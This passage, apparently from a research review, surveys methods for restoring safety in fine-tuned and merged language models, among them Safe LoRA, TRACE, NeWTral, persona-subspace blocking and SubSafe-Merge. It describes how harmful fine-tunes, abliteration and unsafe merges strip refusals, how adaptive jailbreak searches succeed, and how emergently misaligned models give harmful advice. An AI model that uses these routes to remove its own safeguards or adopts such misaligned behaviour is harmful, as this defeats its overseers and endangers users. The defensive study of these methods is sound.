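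If safety had its own subspace, alignment and harmful training should overlap strongly, since they change safety in opposite directions. All pairs of updates overlapped more than expected by chance, but the overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the highest in any layer of any model. Maths training and harmful training overlapped more. This may be because those two fine-tunes started from the same model and used the same training settings, but that doesn't explain the results for the models trained only on safe answers, where maths training overlapped most with the safety training itself.

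The fourth experiment applied the same measure to activations. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts didn't always overlap more with each other than with activations from maths prompts. This may be compatible with the evidence that deleting one direction from the activations stops a model from refusing, because the overlap measure uses the directions along which activations vary most, and a direction that controls refusal may account for little of that variation. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such directions exist within a given model, but deny that this establishes a stable set of directions specific to safety, which Safe LoRA needs.

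The findings also held for a model aligned with DPO and for projections applied to one layer at a time. However, the evidence only concerns linear subspaces, and all the interventions filtered an existing update rather than training a new repair.

### Different corrections for different fields

Arazzi and colleagues examined the stability claim in another way, by training pairs of adapters for eight fields, including medicine, law and chemistry. They trained both adapters in each pair on the same material, but added safety examples for one of them. The difference between the two adapters is the correction that would make the unsafe one safe.

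If one direction worked for every field, the corrections for different fields should resemble one another. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average cosine between two fields' corrections was 0.028, and none of the 5,488 comparisons had an absolute value above 0.30. At that average, applying even the best multiple of one field's correction would leave about 99.9 per cent of the squared distance to another field's safe adapter.

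That rules out a single fixed direction as a way to reach the safe adapters' weights, but not a shared subspace, because two perpendicular corrections can lie in the same plane. Arazzi and colleagues say that an operation covering several directions remains possible. Part of the low figure may also come from LoRA. Its A matrix normally starts with random values, so two runs that teach the same thing can produce quite different updates. Repeating the training within one field would show how much such updates differ.

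Their repair, called NeWTral, computes a new correction for each adapter. They train neural networks on many pairs of adapters to turn unsafe weights into safe ones. One network makes small changes that preserve the adapter's expertise, and another makes large changes that favour safety. A third chooses a number g between 0 and 1 for each matrix, from simple statistics of its weights, and the repaired matrix is

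(1 − g) × cautious version + g × aggressive version

Whoever publishes the repair has to train a separate set of networks for each base model. A user can then repair an unfamiliar adapter without data or further training.

Across seven models with up to 72 billion weights, average attack success fell from about 70 to 13 per cent, and answers to harmless questions stayed close to those of the original adapters. The starting models had never learned to refuse, so the networks were adding refusal rather than restoring it. On 14 adapters that Arazzi and colleagues downloaded from a public site, the share of harmful answers fell much less, from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent.

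Several results from Arazzi and colleagues suggest that a repair doesn't have to match the correction that safety training would have produced. The cautious network's changes had an average cosine of 0.10 with that correction, yet lowered attack success by 22 to 51 points, depending on the model. The aggressive network moved the adapters for all fields to nearly the same place, with an average cosine of 0.909 between them, which made them much safer but removed a lot of their expertise. The repair also worked on fields left out of the networks' training, with attack success at most about 7 points higher. The networks must have learned something that applies across fields, even though the corrections look almost unrelated.

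The repairs also changed activations more uniformly than they changed weights. For an adapter outside the training set, the repair pushed activations on harmful prompts strongly along a refusal direction that Arazzi and colleagues had fixed in advance. It moved activations on harmless questions in the adapter's field about a sixth as far. Different weight changes can apparently have much the same effect on what later layers receive.

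### One patch for many fine-tunes

In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) use one fixed repair for all fine-tunes of the same model. They consider a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' data and can't predict what that data will contain. Fine-tuning changes all the weights, but the repair is a LoRA adapter, φ, which the company trains beforehand and adds to every customer's model.

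To train it, Li and colleagues deliberately damage a copy of the model a little at a time. Each round has two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, update the model's weights θ on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary tasks.
2. With θ frozen, update φ so that the model with the patch refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

The patch therefore has to work on a series of increasingly damaged models. RESTA's vector, by contrast, comes from one bad fine-tune, and nothing in its training rewards preserving performance on other tasks.

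Li and colleagues tested the patch on models trained for five epochs on harmful datasets that it had never seen. The figures are the percentages of safe answers to harmful requests:

| Model and number of harmful examples | No repair | RESTA | Safe LoRA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 100 | 18 | 99 | 18 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 500 | 10 | 15 | 8 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 1,000 | 11 | 8 | 23 | 100 |
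| Qwen3.5-9B, 100 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 500 | 5 | 3 | 53 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 38 | 100 |

When the customers' data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, the patched models gave safe answers at least 94 per cent of the time, and their task scores stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models' scores. After 30 epochs of harmful training, the lowest safety rate was still 98.7 per cent.

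TRACE's patch must change behaviour without restoring the original weights, because a full fine-tune usually changes a matrix in far more directions than a low-rank patch can reach. If an update has singular values of 3, 2 and 1, its squared size is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and the best possible rank-one correction removes 9 of that, or 64 per cent. TRACE's patch can't be fitted to the update in this way, because it is finished before the customer's fine-tune begins.

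Li and colleagues suggest that safety remains tied to a few critical directions, however much the other weights change. Their results fit this explanation, but would also fit a patch that learned a new way to refuse. They leave finer judgements about what is safe to future work, so it's unclear how the patched models handle harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. A patch that makes the model refuse whenever it sees alarming words could score very well on these tests.

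### Why a small repair can work without a subspace of its own

TRACE and the experiments of Ponkshe and colleagues are compatible. Because a weight matrix has inputs as well as outputs, a small repair can use directions that other behaviors also use.

Suppose later layers use one output of a matrix for two jobs. A higher value gives better answers on maths prompts, and a value of at least 2 leads to a refusal on harmful prompts. The original matrix gives 2 for both kinds of prompt. A fine-tune raises the value to 5 on maths prompts and lowers it to 0 on harmful ones.

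Filtering the update by its output directions can't fix this. Keeping that output direction preserves both the maths gain and the harm. Removing it returns both values to 2, which restores refusal but loses the maths gain. Ponkshe and colleagues found this pattern. But if the two kinds of prompt differ in the matrix's input, a rank-one patch can respond only to the harmful kind and add 2 to the same output. The values are then 5 for maths and 2 for harmful prompts, so the repair works even though safety and maths share that output direction.

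Real prompts don't divide so neatly, but TRACE trains the patch on both refusals and ordinary tasks, which pushes it towards this kind of selectivity. An alignment update isn't guaranteed to be selective in this way. CSULoRA filters by input as well as output, but it takes both sets of directions from the alignment update, which also taught the model to be helpful.

Li and colleagues also tried their patch inside older methods. When they added it to the weights in place of RESTA's usual vector, the best safety rate for a harmful fine-tune rose from 74.4 to 97.8 per cent. At the same repair strength, a harmless fine-tune's score on its own task rose from 6.3 to 46.3. The patch brought no clear benefit in Safe LoRA, which uses it only to define a projection.

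## Must a repair act in the layers that were changed?

A repair like TRACE's can work without matching the directions in which a fine-tune moved the weights. The next-layer formula shows that, in a simple network, the repair doesn't always have to be in the layers that the fine-tune changed either. The assumption that the problem must be in those layers has also been tested in real language models, but the most careful test concerns facts, not safety.

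### Finding a fact and changing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared where a model seems to store a fact with where an edit can most easily change it. To locate a fact they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching with three steps:

1. Give the model a prompt about the Space Needle that ends just before the name of its city. In their example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
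2. Add random noise to the vectors for the words "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Keep the noise, but copy in the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers from the clean run, at one token.

The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that the copying restores. If copying raises the probability to 0.462, the effect is (0.462 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001) = 0.5. A large effect means those layers carry information about the fact.

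To change a fact they used ROME, an existing method that makes a rank-one change to the output matrix of one MLP block, so that the model gives a chosen wrong answer. Where p is the probability of that answer, the success of the edit is

(p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

A score of 1 means the model now gives the new answer a probability of 1. ROME's developers had chosen layer 6 of the 28 in GPT-J, a 6-billion-weight model, because tracing effects were largest on average in the early layers.

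Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J could state correctly and tried editing each one at nine layers. If it helps to edit a fact where it is stored, facts with a strong tracing effect at a layer should be the easiest to rewrite there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, slightly opposite to this prediction, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to only 94.8 per cent.

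These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods, including ordinary training restricted to one layer or to five, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left much more to explain, yet tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Knowing where the fact was didn't help even with erasure, the goal most like a safety repair.

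Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing shows where information travels through the model as it is now, while editing depends on where a change would most affect the answer. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 add 1, 6 and 1 to the score for "Seattle", which then beats "Paris" by 8 to 3. Tracing would point to layer 6. But an edit to layer 7 that adds 10 to the score for "Paris" would change the answer just as well, even though layer 6 still adds 6 to "Seattle". They offer this kind of overriding as a hypothesis and find it somewhat surprising, since later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones.

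The choice of layer still matters, as the failures at the last layer show, but tracing doesn't identify the best one. The evidence also comes from testing two older models on short factual prompts, and it concerns knowledge they learned in pre-training. Someone repairing a fine-tuned model may have ΔW and know exactly which weights changed, which is different information from a tracing result.

### Copying attention heads from the original model

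An exploratory experiment from August 2026 compared the two kinds of knowledge directly. A researcher ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned with a LoRA adapter to give bad medical advice, alongside the original model on the same prompts. During each run, the repair copied the outputs of selected components from the original model into the fine-tuned one.

The researcher ranked 1,008 components (784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks) by how much the adapter had changed them, then tested the top 200 one at a time on multiple-choice medical questions. The search then combined the best ones, rejecting any that disturbed the model's answers to science questions too much. The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP slices.

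A language model that didn't know which method had produced which answer then judged the answers to 36 new medical questions:

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, no repair | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| 17 heads copied from the original | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| One direction removed from the activations | 10 | 8 | 18 |
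| Instruction to be safe in the prompt | 10 | 3 | 23 |

The components that the adapter changed most were not the ones that most influenced the advice. The rank correlation between change and influence was −0.167. According to the researcher, the adapter acted on MLP output matrices, so the successful repair was in a different type of component.

That last point is uncertain, because if the adapter had changed only MLP weights, it's hard to see how attention heads could have ranked among the 200 most changed components. Some of the 17 heads may have changed too, in which case the repair acted partly on components that had been changed.

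Copying a head's output from the original model can also undo some effects of damage in earlier layers. If the adapter damages an MLP block in layer 10, a head in layer 12 receives bad input and produces bad output, even if its own weights are intact. The original model computes that head's output from undamaged input, so copying it removes the effect of the layer 10 damage on the head's output. The experiment therefore shows that the bad advice passes through these heads, but not that editing the heads' weights could remove it. The repair also requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one, and the researcher hasn't built a version that changes the weights instead.

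The experiment was also small and used one random seed and one judge. On a Llama model with a similar adapter, the method raised safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model, but only after the researcher loosened a setting that made the search stop too early. In the Qwen model, copying the heads also shifted the scores on unrelated science questions much more than copying 17 random components did, although accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general push towards the original model's answers.

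### Blocking a persona in activations and in weights

Research on emergent misalignment has compared blocking the same directions at two different points. One theory is that narrow harmful training makes a model adopt a generally bad persona that it could already represent before the training. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such a persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description.

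Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference in each of four subject areas, giving one subspace per area. The average overlap between these subspaces was 0.513, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones about 0.0008.

Removing the persona subspace from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to 0.0 per cent. Removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf then removed the persona subspace from the weight gradients instead, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream couldn't learn to write along it. This left the rate of misaligned answers almost unchanged, at 26.6 per cent compared with 26.7 per cent without the restriction.

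One possible reason is that a matrix's output along a direction can grow even if its weights along that direction stay fixed. Suppose a matrix multiplies some input by 2 and writes the result along the persona direction. Blocking the gradient keeps the 2 fixed, but if training changes earlier layers so that the input rises from 1 to 5, the output along the persona direction still rises from 2 to 10. Removing the direction from the activations deletes that output, whether it came from a change in the weights or in the input.

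The two experiments also differed in other ways, however. The fine-tunes with blocked activations trained adapters on seven kinds of matrix, while those with blocked gradients trained adapters on only two. Blocking the activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow harmful task. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to 0.000, whereas it was 0.819 when Nadaf blocked the gradients. So blocking the activations may have worked by preventing the model from learning to give bad advice of any kind.

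Both of these are ways of preventing the problem. Repairing a finished fine-tune was harder. Removing the persona subspace from the activations of a model that was already misaligned eliminated only about 36 per cent of the misalignment. Weight edits did worse:

- Nadaf subtracted the persona component from the fine-tune's weight changes. It made up only 0.3 per cent of the total change, and subtracting it didn't reduce misalignment.
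- In another edit, Nadaf projected the persona directions out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Adding the persona to the activations then brought misalignment back at the same strength as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the persona again from the edited model, about 97 per cent of it lay inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

These edits changed matrices that the fine-tune had also changed, so editing the right module wasn't enough. The edited directions came from activations and apparently had little to do with the directions in which training had moved the weights. Nadaf derived a different set of weight directions from the fine-tunes' updates, which were concentrated in those directions about a hundred times more strongly than chance. Barring a new fine-tune from using them lowered misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6 to 20.9 per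 cent, and made the model much worse at portraying a bad character when asked to. Nadaf didn't try editing these directions after training, so a repair there might still work.

### The training method affects where the problem goes

Different training methods can produce different weight changes and behaviour from the same data. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, using either a rank-32 LoRA adapter on all the linear layers or full fine-tuning. Over four runs of each method, 3.4 per cent of the LoRA models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3 per cent after full fine-tuning.

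They also measured how much of each weight update lay along a persona direction. They took the share of the update's squared size along that direction and divided it by the share expected by chance. With insecure code as training data, this ratio was 3.68 for LoRA and 1.43 for full fine-tuning. With secure code, the ratios were 1.71 and 1.45, so only LoRA on insecure code stood out.

The persona direction accounts for only about 0.07 per cent of the LoRA update's squared size. That is 3.68 times the share expected by chance, which is 1/5120 because the model's vectors have 5,120 entries. Projecting the direction out would therefore leave more than 99.9 per cent of the update's squared size in place. Nadaf's failed subtraction removed a similarly small part.

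Drake and Eberstadt suggest that full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill but a small adapter doesn't, so training the adapter uses the bad persona already in the model. Their results with adapters of different sizes fit this idea, since misaligned answers fell from 10.4 per cent at rank 1 to 1.3 per cent at rank 64, although each figure comes from a single run.

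The pattern doesn't always hold, though. One of five LoRA runs on the instruction-tuned model produced almost no misalignment. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters showed little misalignment at any rank. When the data was openly bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning did make the 32-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned, in about 22 per cent of answers. The concentration in the weights didn't appear when Drake and Eberstadt used a persona direction they had built independently of their misalignment tests.

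A repair that assumes every misaligned model uses the persona in the same way can also make things worse. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from the persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from about 19 to 28 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model, and from about 24 to 50 per cent in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering along random directions didn't cause a rise. This need not contradict Nadaf's result, because projection sets the persona component to zero, whereas steering can push it below zero. Training may then compensate by pushing the component back up, and that push would remain after the steering stops.

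### Retraining with a fresh adapter

A repairer can also leave the damaged weights as they are and train new ones on top. This is how Askin and colleagues repaired their emergently misaligned models. They merged the harmful adapter into the base model, attached a fresh adapter and trained it on 4,100 good answers. The final weights in each matrix were

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where B₁A₁ is the harmful update, which stays frozen, and B₂A₂ is the repair.

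Askin and colleagues tested three models on every pairing of 12 harmful datasets with 12 good ones, and most repairs worked whether or not the paired datasets matched in topic or task. But the repair was always in the same modules as the damage, because both rank-32 adapters covered all the attention and MLP matrices. Within those modules, the second adapter could use different directions from the first, because its A matrix started from new random values. They didn't report how much the two updates overlapped, so their results don't show whether the repair cancelled the harmful update or worked around it.

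Training the models to match the word probabilities of an aligned teacher model also repaired them, even when the training text came from the harmful dataset. The teacher's probabilities at each point mattered more than the text itself.

### Repairing with a different method

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested whether a repair has to use the same training method as the attack. They used six methods to make models answer harmful requests, then tried to repair each of the resulting models with all six. Four of the methods imitate example answers:

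- LoRA in its standard form.
- QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on a model with its weights rounded to 4 bits.
- AdaLoRA, which gives a higher rank to the matrices that seem to matter more.
- IA3, which trains no new matrices and only learns to scale certain activations up or down.

The other two are DPO and ORPO. Like DPO, ORPO compares pairs of answers, but it also imitates the preferred one.

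ORPO was the most effective attack. It raised the average share of unsafe answers across four models from 29 to 75 per cent, while LoRA raised it to 59 per cent and DPO to 42 per cent. DPO was the weakest of these three attacks, but it generally restored the most safety in Llama-3.1-8B. It did less well on models that LoRA or QLoRA had damaged, and it reduced general ability. The best repair method was therefore often different from the attack method.

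Zhang and colleagues used the same LoRA configuration for ORPO and DPO, so where the changes were made doesn't explain the difference between them. They point to the training data instead. Refusals all look much alike, so an attack can replace them effectively by training the model to imitate harmful answers. Safe answers are more varied, so a model that imitates them may only pick up their style, while comparing pairs of answers teaches it what makes one safer than the other.

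An extra test on Gemma-2-9B supports the view that the training objective can matter more than the number of weights changed. Full fine-tuning on harmful answers changed every weight and raised unsafe answers from 2 to 51 per cent. ORPO changed less than 1 per cent as many weights and raised unsafe answers to 80 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues applied the repairs to the Gemma models even though most of the attacks on those models had failed. Three of the repairs, LoRA, QLoRA and ORPO, made the models less safe.

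Zhang and colleagues also alternated attack and repair on Llama for five rounds, using ORPO each time and merging each adapter into the model before training the next. Over the five rounds, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after the attacks and more after the repairs. The same thing happened when the repair used the same questions and answers as the attack, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. Training on reversed labels in the same modules therefore doesn't reverse the original weight changes. Each round adds a new change to the earlier ones, and general ability declined slightly as they accumulated.

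### How quickly does retraining work?

If a few dozen good examples could permanently reverse emergent misalignment, it would hardly matter where the repair was made. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first seemed to find this. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples. The repair also appeared to protect the model from becoming misaligned again, since it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

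But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues made new safe answers about as long as the risky ones and repeated the experiment. This time the repaired model lost its apparent immunity and became misaligned again when they retrained it on risky advice.

They conclude that the rapid realignment resulted largely from the difference in length, but their results support a narrower conclusion. The model still realigned soon after the switch to safe answers of matching length, and only its resistance to a second attack clearly disappeared. They tested each checkpoint on eight questions, with 50 answers to each. They don't explain how longer answers could have protected the model.

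This is a reason to distrust claims about how quickly a repair works or how long it lasts, unless the good and bad answers have similar lengths. It matters less for whether retraining works at all. Askin and colleagues measured misalignment at the end of training on thousands of examples, so their main result doesn't depend on a sudden recovery after 40 examples.

Rao and colleagues also looked for signs of these changes in the weights. Earlier research had found that an adapter's direction of learning turns sharply when a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw one such turn in the first round of harmful training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and they saw none in later rounds. An auditor who watched only the direction of the adapter's weights couldn't have told when the model became misaligned or when it recovered.

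### Changing only the location

None of these studies varied only the layers where a safety repair acts. Askin and colleagues varied the repair data but always trained the same modules. Zhang and colleagues varied the adapter type and the training objective together. Nadaf blocked the same subspace in two places, but in fine-tunes that trained different matrices. The study that copied attention heads searched for whichever components worked best and did not try training a repair in the layers that had changed.

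Hase and colleagues come closest to testing this, since they applied the same edit to the same fact at different layers in turn. Their results suggest that many layers can work equally well, but rewriting one fact is a much smaller task than restoring refusal across all kinds of harmful requests.

Bolla and colleagues found another hint that a repair may not need to act where the fault is. After 25 steps of training, adapters confined to the MLP blocks did as well as adapters that also covered attention, even though one of the injected faults was in an attention head. But the other faults were in the MLP blocks, which both kinds of adapter could change.

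A direct test would start with a harmful adapter confined to known layers, such as layers 8 to 15 of a 32-layer model. Researchers would merge it into the model, then train four separate repair adapters, one in those layers and one each in layers 0 to 7, 16 to 23 and 24 to 31. If the model's layers all have the same shape, the repairs could have the same rank and number of trainable weights, and use the same examples for the same number of steps. The learning rate would need separate tuning for each location, because a rate that suits early layers may be too high or too low for late ones. Adding the same four adapters to the undamaged model would show whether some layers are better places to teach refusal regardless of the damage.

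## What happens when the problem arrives through a merge?

Most of the experiments so far involved one harmful fine-tune of one model. A merged model combines several fine-tunes, known as donors. If only one donor is harmful, its changes are mixed with the other donors' changes.

### How a merge mixes its donors

Most merging methods produce weights of the form

θ + λ₁f(τ₁) + λ₂f(τ₂) + …

where θ is the shared base model, each τ is a donor's task vector and each λ is the coefficient for that donor. The function f depends on the method. Task arithmetic leaves τ unchanged. DARE sets random entries to zero and scales up the rest. TIES drops small entries, and where donors push a weight in opposite directions it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.

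Suppose the base has two weights, (1, 1). A coding donor has the task vector (2, 0). A medical donor has (2, 4), where the 2 is medical skill and the 4 is a loss of refusal. Adding both with coefficients of 0.5 gives

(1, 1) + (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (3, 3)

Anyone who has the medical donor and its coefficient can subtract (1, 2) from the merged model. This leaves (2, 1), which is what the merge would have produced without that donor, but it also removes the medical skill. Someone who has only the base and the merged model can compute the total change, (2, 2), but can't isolate the medical donor's contribution, because the same total could have come from donors with (4, 0) and (0, 4), or from a single donor with (4, 4).

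Missing coefficients are a smaller problem than missing donors, because the repairer can calculate the coefficients from the donors' task vectors. If those vectors are (2, 0) and (2, 4) and the merged change is (2, 2), solving λ₁(2, 0) + λ₂(2, 4) = (2, 2) gives 0.5 for each coefficient. A real model has billions of such equations and only a handful of unknowns. The repairer can then subtract the bad donor's contribution if the merge was a plain weighted sum, but not if it used TIES. Suppose the bad donor changes a weight by 3 and another donor changes it by −2. TIES keeps the 3 and discards the −2. Subtracting the 3 leaves no change, whereas a merge without the bad donor would have included the −2, so the repairer has to run the merge again without that donor.

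Public records of donors are also unreliable. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, sampled 80 public LoRA adapters and found that only 7.5 per cent passed two basic checks, for a matching base model and a non-trivial change to the weights. One adapter listed for Llama-3.1 came from a fine-tune of Llama-3. Including it in a four-donor merge lowered accuracy on school maths by 21.7 percentage points, compared with 9.2 when a sound adapter replaced it. Neither check shows whether an adapter is harmful.

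Someone repairing a merged model can't assume that the merge coefficients are positive. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the coefficients that scored best on 200 maths problems, the maths donor's coefficient was −0.5.

### How safe are merged models?

In 2024, Hammoud and colleagues showed that one misaligned donor can make a merged model unsafe even when the other donors are aligned. In *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six aligned models on ordinary tasks such as maths and coding, then merged each model's fine-tunes in pairs. Attack success on plain harmful requests was 0.0 per cent for all six. The two results are compatible because the donors in the newer study were safe before merging.

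In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary merged models also stayed about as safe as their donors. The least safe merged model gave harmful answers to 24.0 per cent of requests, compared with 25.0 and 21.9 per cent for its donors. But Li and colleagues also built models that each pass safety tests and become unsafe when merged, so testing the donors can't replace testing the merged model.

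A merge can also create a fault by accident, because averaging weights doesn't average what the models do. For example, suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1. In one donor the weights change to (2, 0.5), and in another they change to (0.5, 2). Both donors still return their input unchanged, but a model with their average weights, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by about 1.56.

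Song and Zheng give a bound on how bad this can get. If θ₁ and θ₂ are two models, the loss of their average exceeds the average of their losses by at most

(L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

where L limits how sharply the loss can curve. Donors that have moved only a little from the same base are close together, which keeps the possible error small.

Perpendicular task vectors don't guarantee that a merged model keeps both skills either. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two fine-tunes of a small Gemma model in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. One rated how harmful medical requests were on a four-level scale, and the other refused jailbreaks. Their task vectors had a cosine of only 0.011. Across four merging methods, the merged models still refused 81 to 85 per cent of jailbreaks, compared with 88.0 per cent before merging, but accuracy at rating harm fell from 77.0 per cent to at most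 12.9 per cent.

Choudhary and colleagues blame the size of the updates, since the refusal donor had changed each layer four to five times as much as the rating donor. That can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four methods still reached no more than 10.5 per cent after they retrained the refusal donor on far fewer examples, which made its large changes much rarer. Halving the rating donor's changes may have been enough to break it.

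They also searched each model for a set of attention heads it needed. The merged models needed up to eight heads, out of 104, that neither donor had needed. The search finds only one of several possible sets, so the exact heads mean little. Still, studying the donors separately may not reveal which parts of the merged model matter.

An aligned model can become less safe even when it is merged with its own pre-trained base. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged the two because the result can be more accurate than either and less overconfident than the aligned model. Toxicity rose as the base's share grew, while scores for hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. They advise testing any such merge thoroughly for safety.

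### Merging selected layers with a safe model

Merging can also repair a model. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, start with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune that has made a model less safe. They train a second adapter on harmful requests with safe answers, then use Safe LoRA's cosine test, usually with a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8, to choose which layers to repair. When a layer's update F fails the test, Safe LoRA would replace it with its projection, while SafeMERGE replaces it with αF + (1 − α)S, where S is the safe adapter's update.

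This changed 28 to 34 of the adapted layers, depending on the model. The table shows the results, in per cent, for models fine-tuned on school maths. Each cell lists the figures for the original model, the fine-tune without repair, Safe LoRA and SafeMERGE.

| Model | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.7 / 27.4 / 26.2 / 27.0 | 5.0 / 27.8 / 10.2 / 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 / 78.2 / 77.9 / 78.5 | 11.3 / 28.3 / 15.1 / 8.8 |
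| Qwen-2-7B | 58.4 / 70.1 / 74.4 / 72.9 | 18.2 / 25.3 / 22.3 / 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6 / 77.0 / 78.1 / 78.4 | 14.2 / 22.1 / 19.4 / 10.1 |

Three of the four repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than the original, so the safe adapter must have made up for the caution the fine-tune had removed and added some more.

It's less clear that the cosine identifies the layers where safety was lost. As with Safe LoRA, an update that undoes alignment can pass the cosine test. When Djuhera and colleagues chose layers by Euclidean distance instead, maths accuracy on Llama-3.1 dropped to 42.1 per cent, far below even the original model's, and harmful answers fell only to 17.4 per cent. The choice of layers evidently matters a great deal for accuracy, but blending the same number of randomly chosen layers would better test whether the method locates the damage.

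### Projecting donors off a safety subspace

*When Skills Meet Safety* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of location in merging. Its repair, SubSafe-Merge, removes the part of a donor that lies inside a safety subspace. This is nearly the opposite of SafeMERGE's rule, which is to intervene on updates that lie mostly outside one.

The rules differ because the subspaces come from different models. Ma and colleagues take the base model and subtract an "abliterated" copy, whose weights have been edited to remove its refusal direction. The difference shows which weight directions the edit changed, and they keep the eight main output directions in each layer. As a check, they removed just the top direction from Qwen2.5-7B. Attack success rose from 20 to 64 per cent, while maths accuracy fell only from 80 to 79 per cent.

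A donor's overlap is the share of its squared size inside the subspace. After the projection, the merged weights are

θ + λ₁Pf(τ₁) + λ₂Pf(τ₂) + …

where P removes the subspace. Projecting each term and then adding gives the same result as adding first and projecting the total. A repairer with the base, its abliterated copy and the merged model could therefore apply this repair without knowing the donors or the coefficients.

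Ma and colleagues tested the repair on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, adding one donor at a time. They measured attack success on 400 plain harmful requests, counting an answer only if two automatic judges both classified it as unsafe. They measured adaptive robustness on 50 of those requests, chosen at random, using an automated search that keeps altering the prompt to get past the model's refusal.

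A model that does well on plain requests can still do badly under attack. With a harmless maths donor, attack success under the search rose from 10 to 28 per cent of the 50 requests for Qwen, but only from 6 to 12 per cent for Llama. Gemma-2-9B with a maths donor complied with 2 per cent of plain requests and 60 per cent of requests wrapped in well-known jailbreak templates. The merge didn't cause this, since Gemma's rate with the templates was already 64 per cent. The zeros that Zhe and colleagues found for plain requests don't rule out weaknesses of this kind.

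For the main repair test, the donor was an uncensored model with an overlap of 0.99. Each cell gives attack success in per cent for the base, the merge and the merge with projection:

| Base | Plain requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.5 / 46.0 / 18.2 | 48 / 54 / 36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.0 / 30.7 / 18.0 | 22 / 34 / 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.3 / 59.0 / 48.0 | 50 / 68 / 66 |

On plain requests, all three models returned to about the level of their base, and maths accuracy hardly changed. This is an easy case, though, because the donor was an abliterated model much like the one that defined the subspace, and it added no maths skill worth keeping. Removing 99 per cent of its squared size is almost the same as leaving the donor out of the merge.

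Mistral was the only model that the projection barely helped under adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which was already weak, and say that a merged model can't be more robust than its base. That doesn't explain why the repaired model seemed worse than the base, although with only 50 requests the gap may be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Mistral's weakness also showed when it was merged with the harmless maths donor. Attack success on plain requests rose from 48.3 to 65.0 per cent. That donor's overlap was 0.0012, so a projection would have removed almost nothing. Harmless maths donors lowered attack success on Qwen and Llama, though mostly because of how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text.

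Donors from other sources are a harder test. Ma and colleagues merged several into Qwen, whose attack success on plain requests was about 20 per cent before merging:

| Donor | Overlap | Attack success, merged (%) | After projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterated, same recipe as the subspace | 0.99 | 46 | 18 |
| Abliterated, different recipe | 0.32 | 62 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned on general instructions | 0.034 | 28 | 29 |
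| Uncensored by further training | 0.001 | 47 | 45 |

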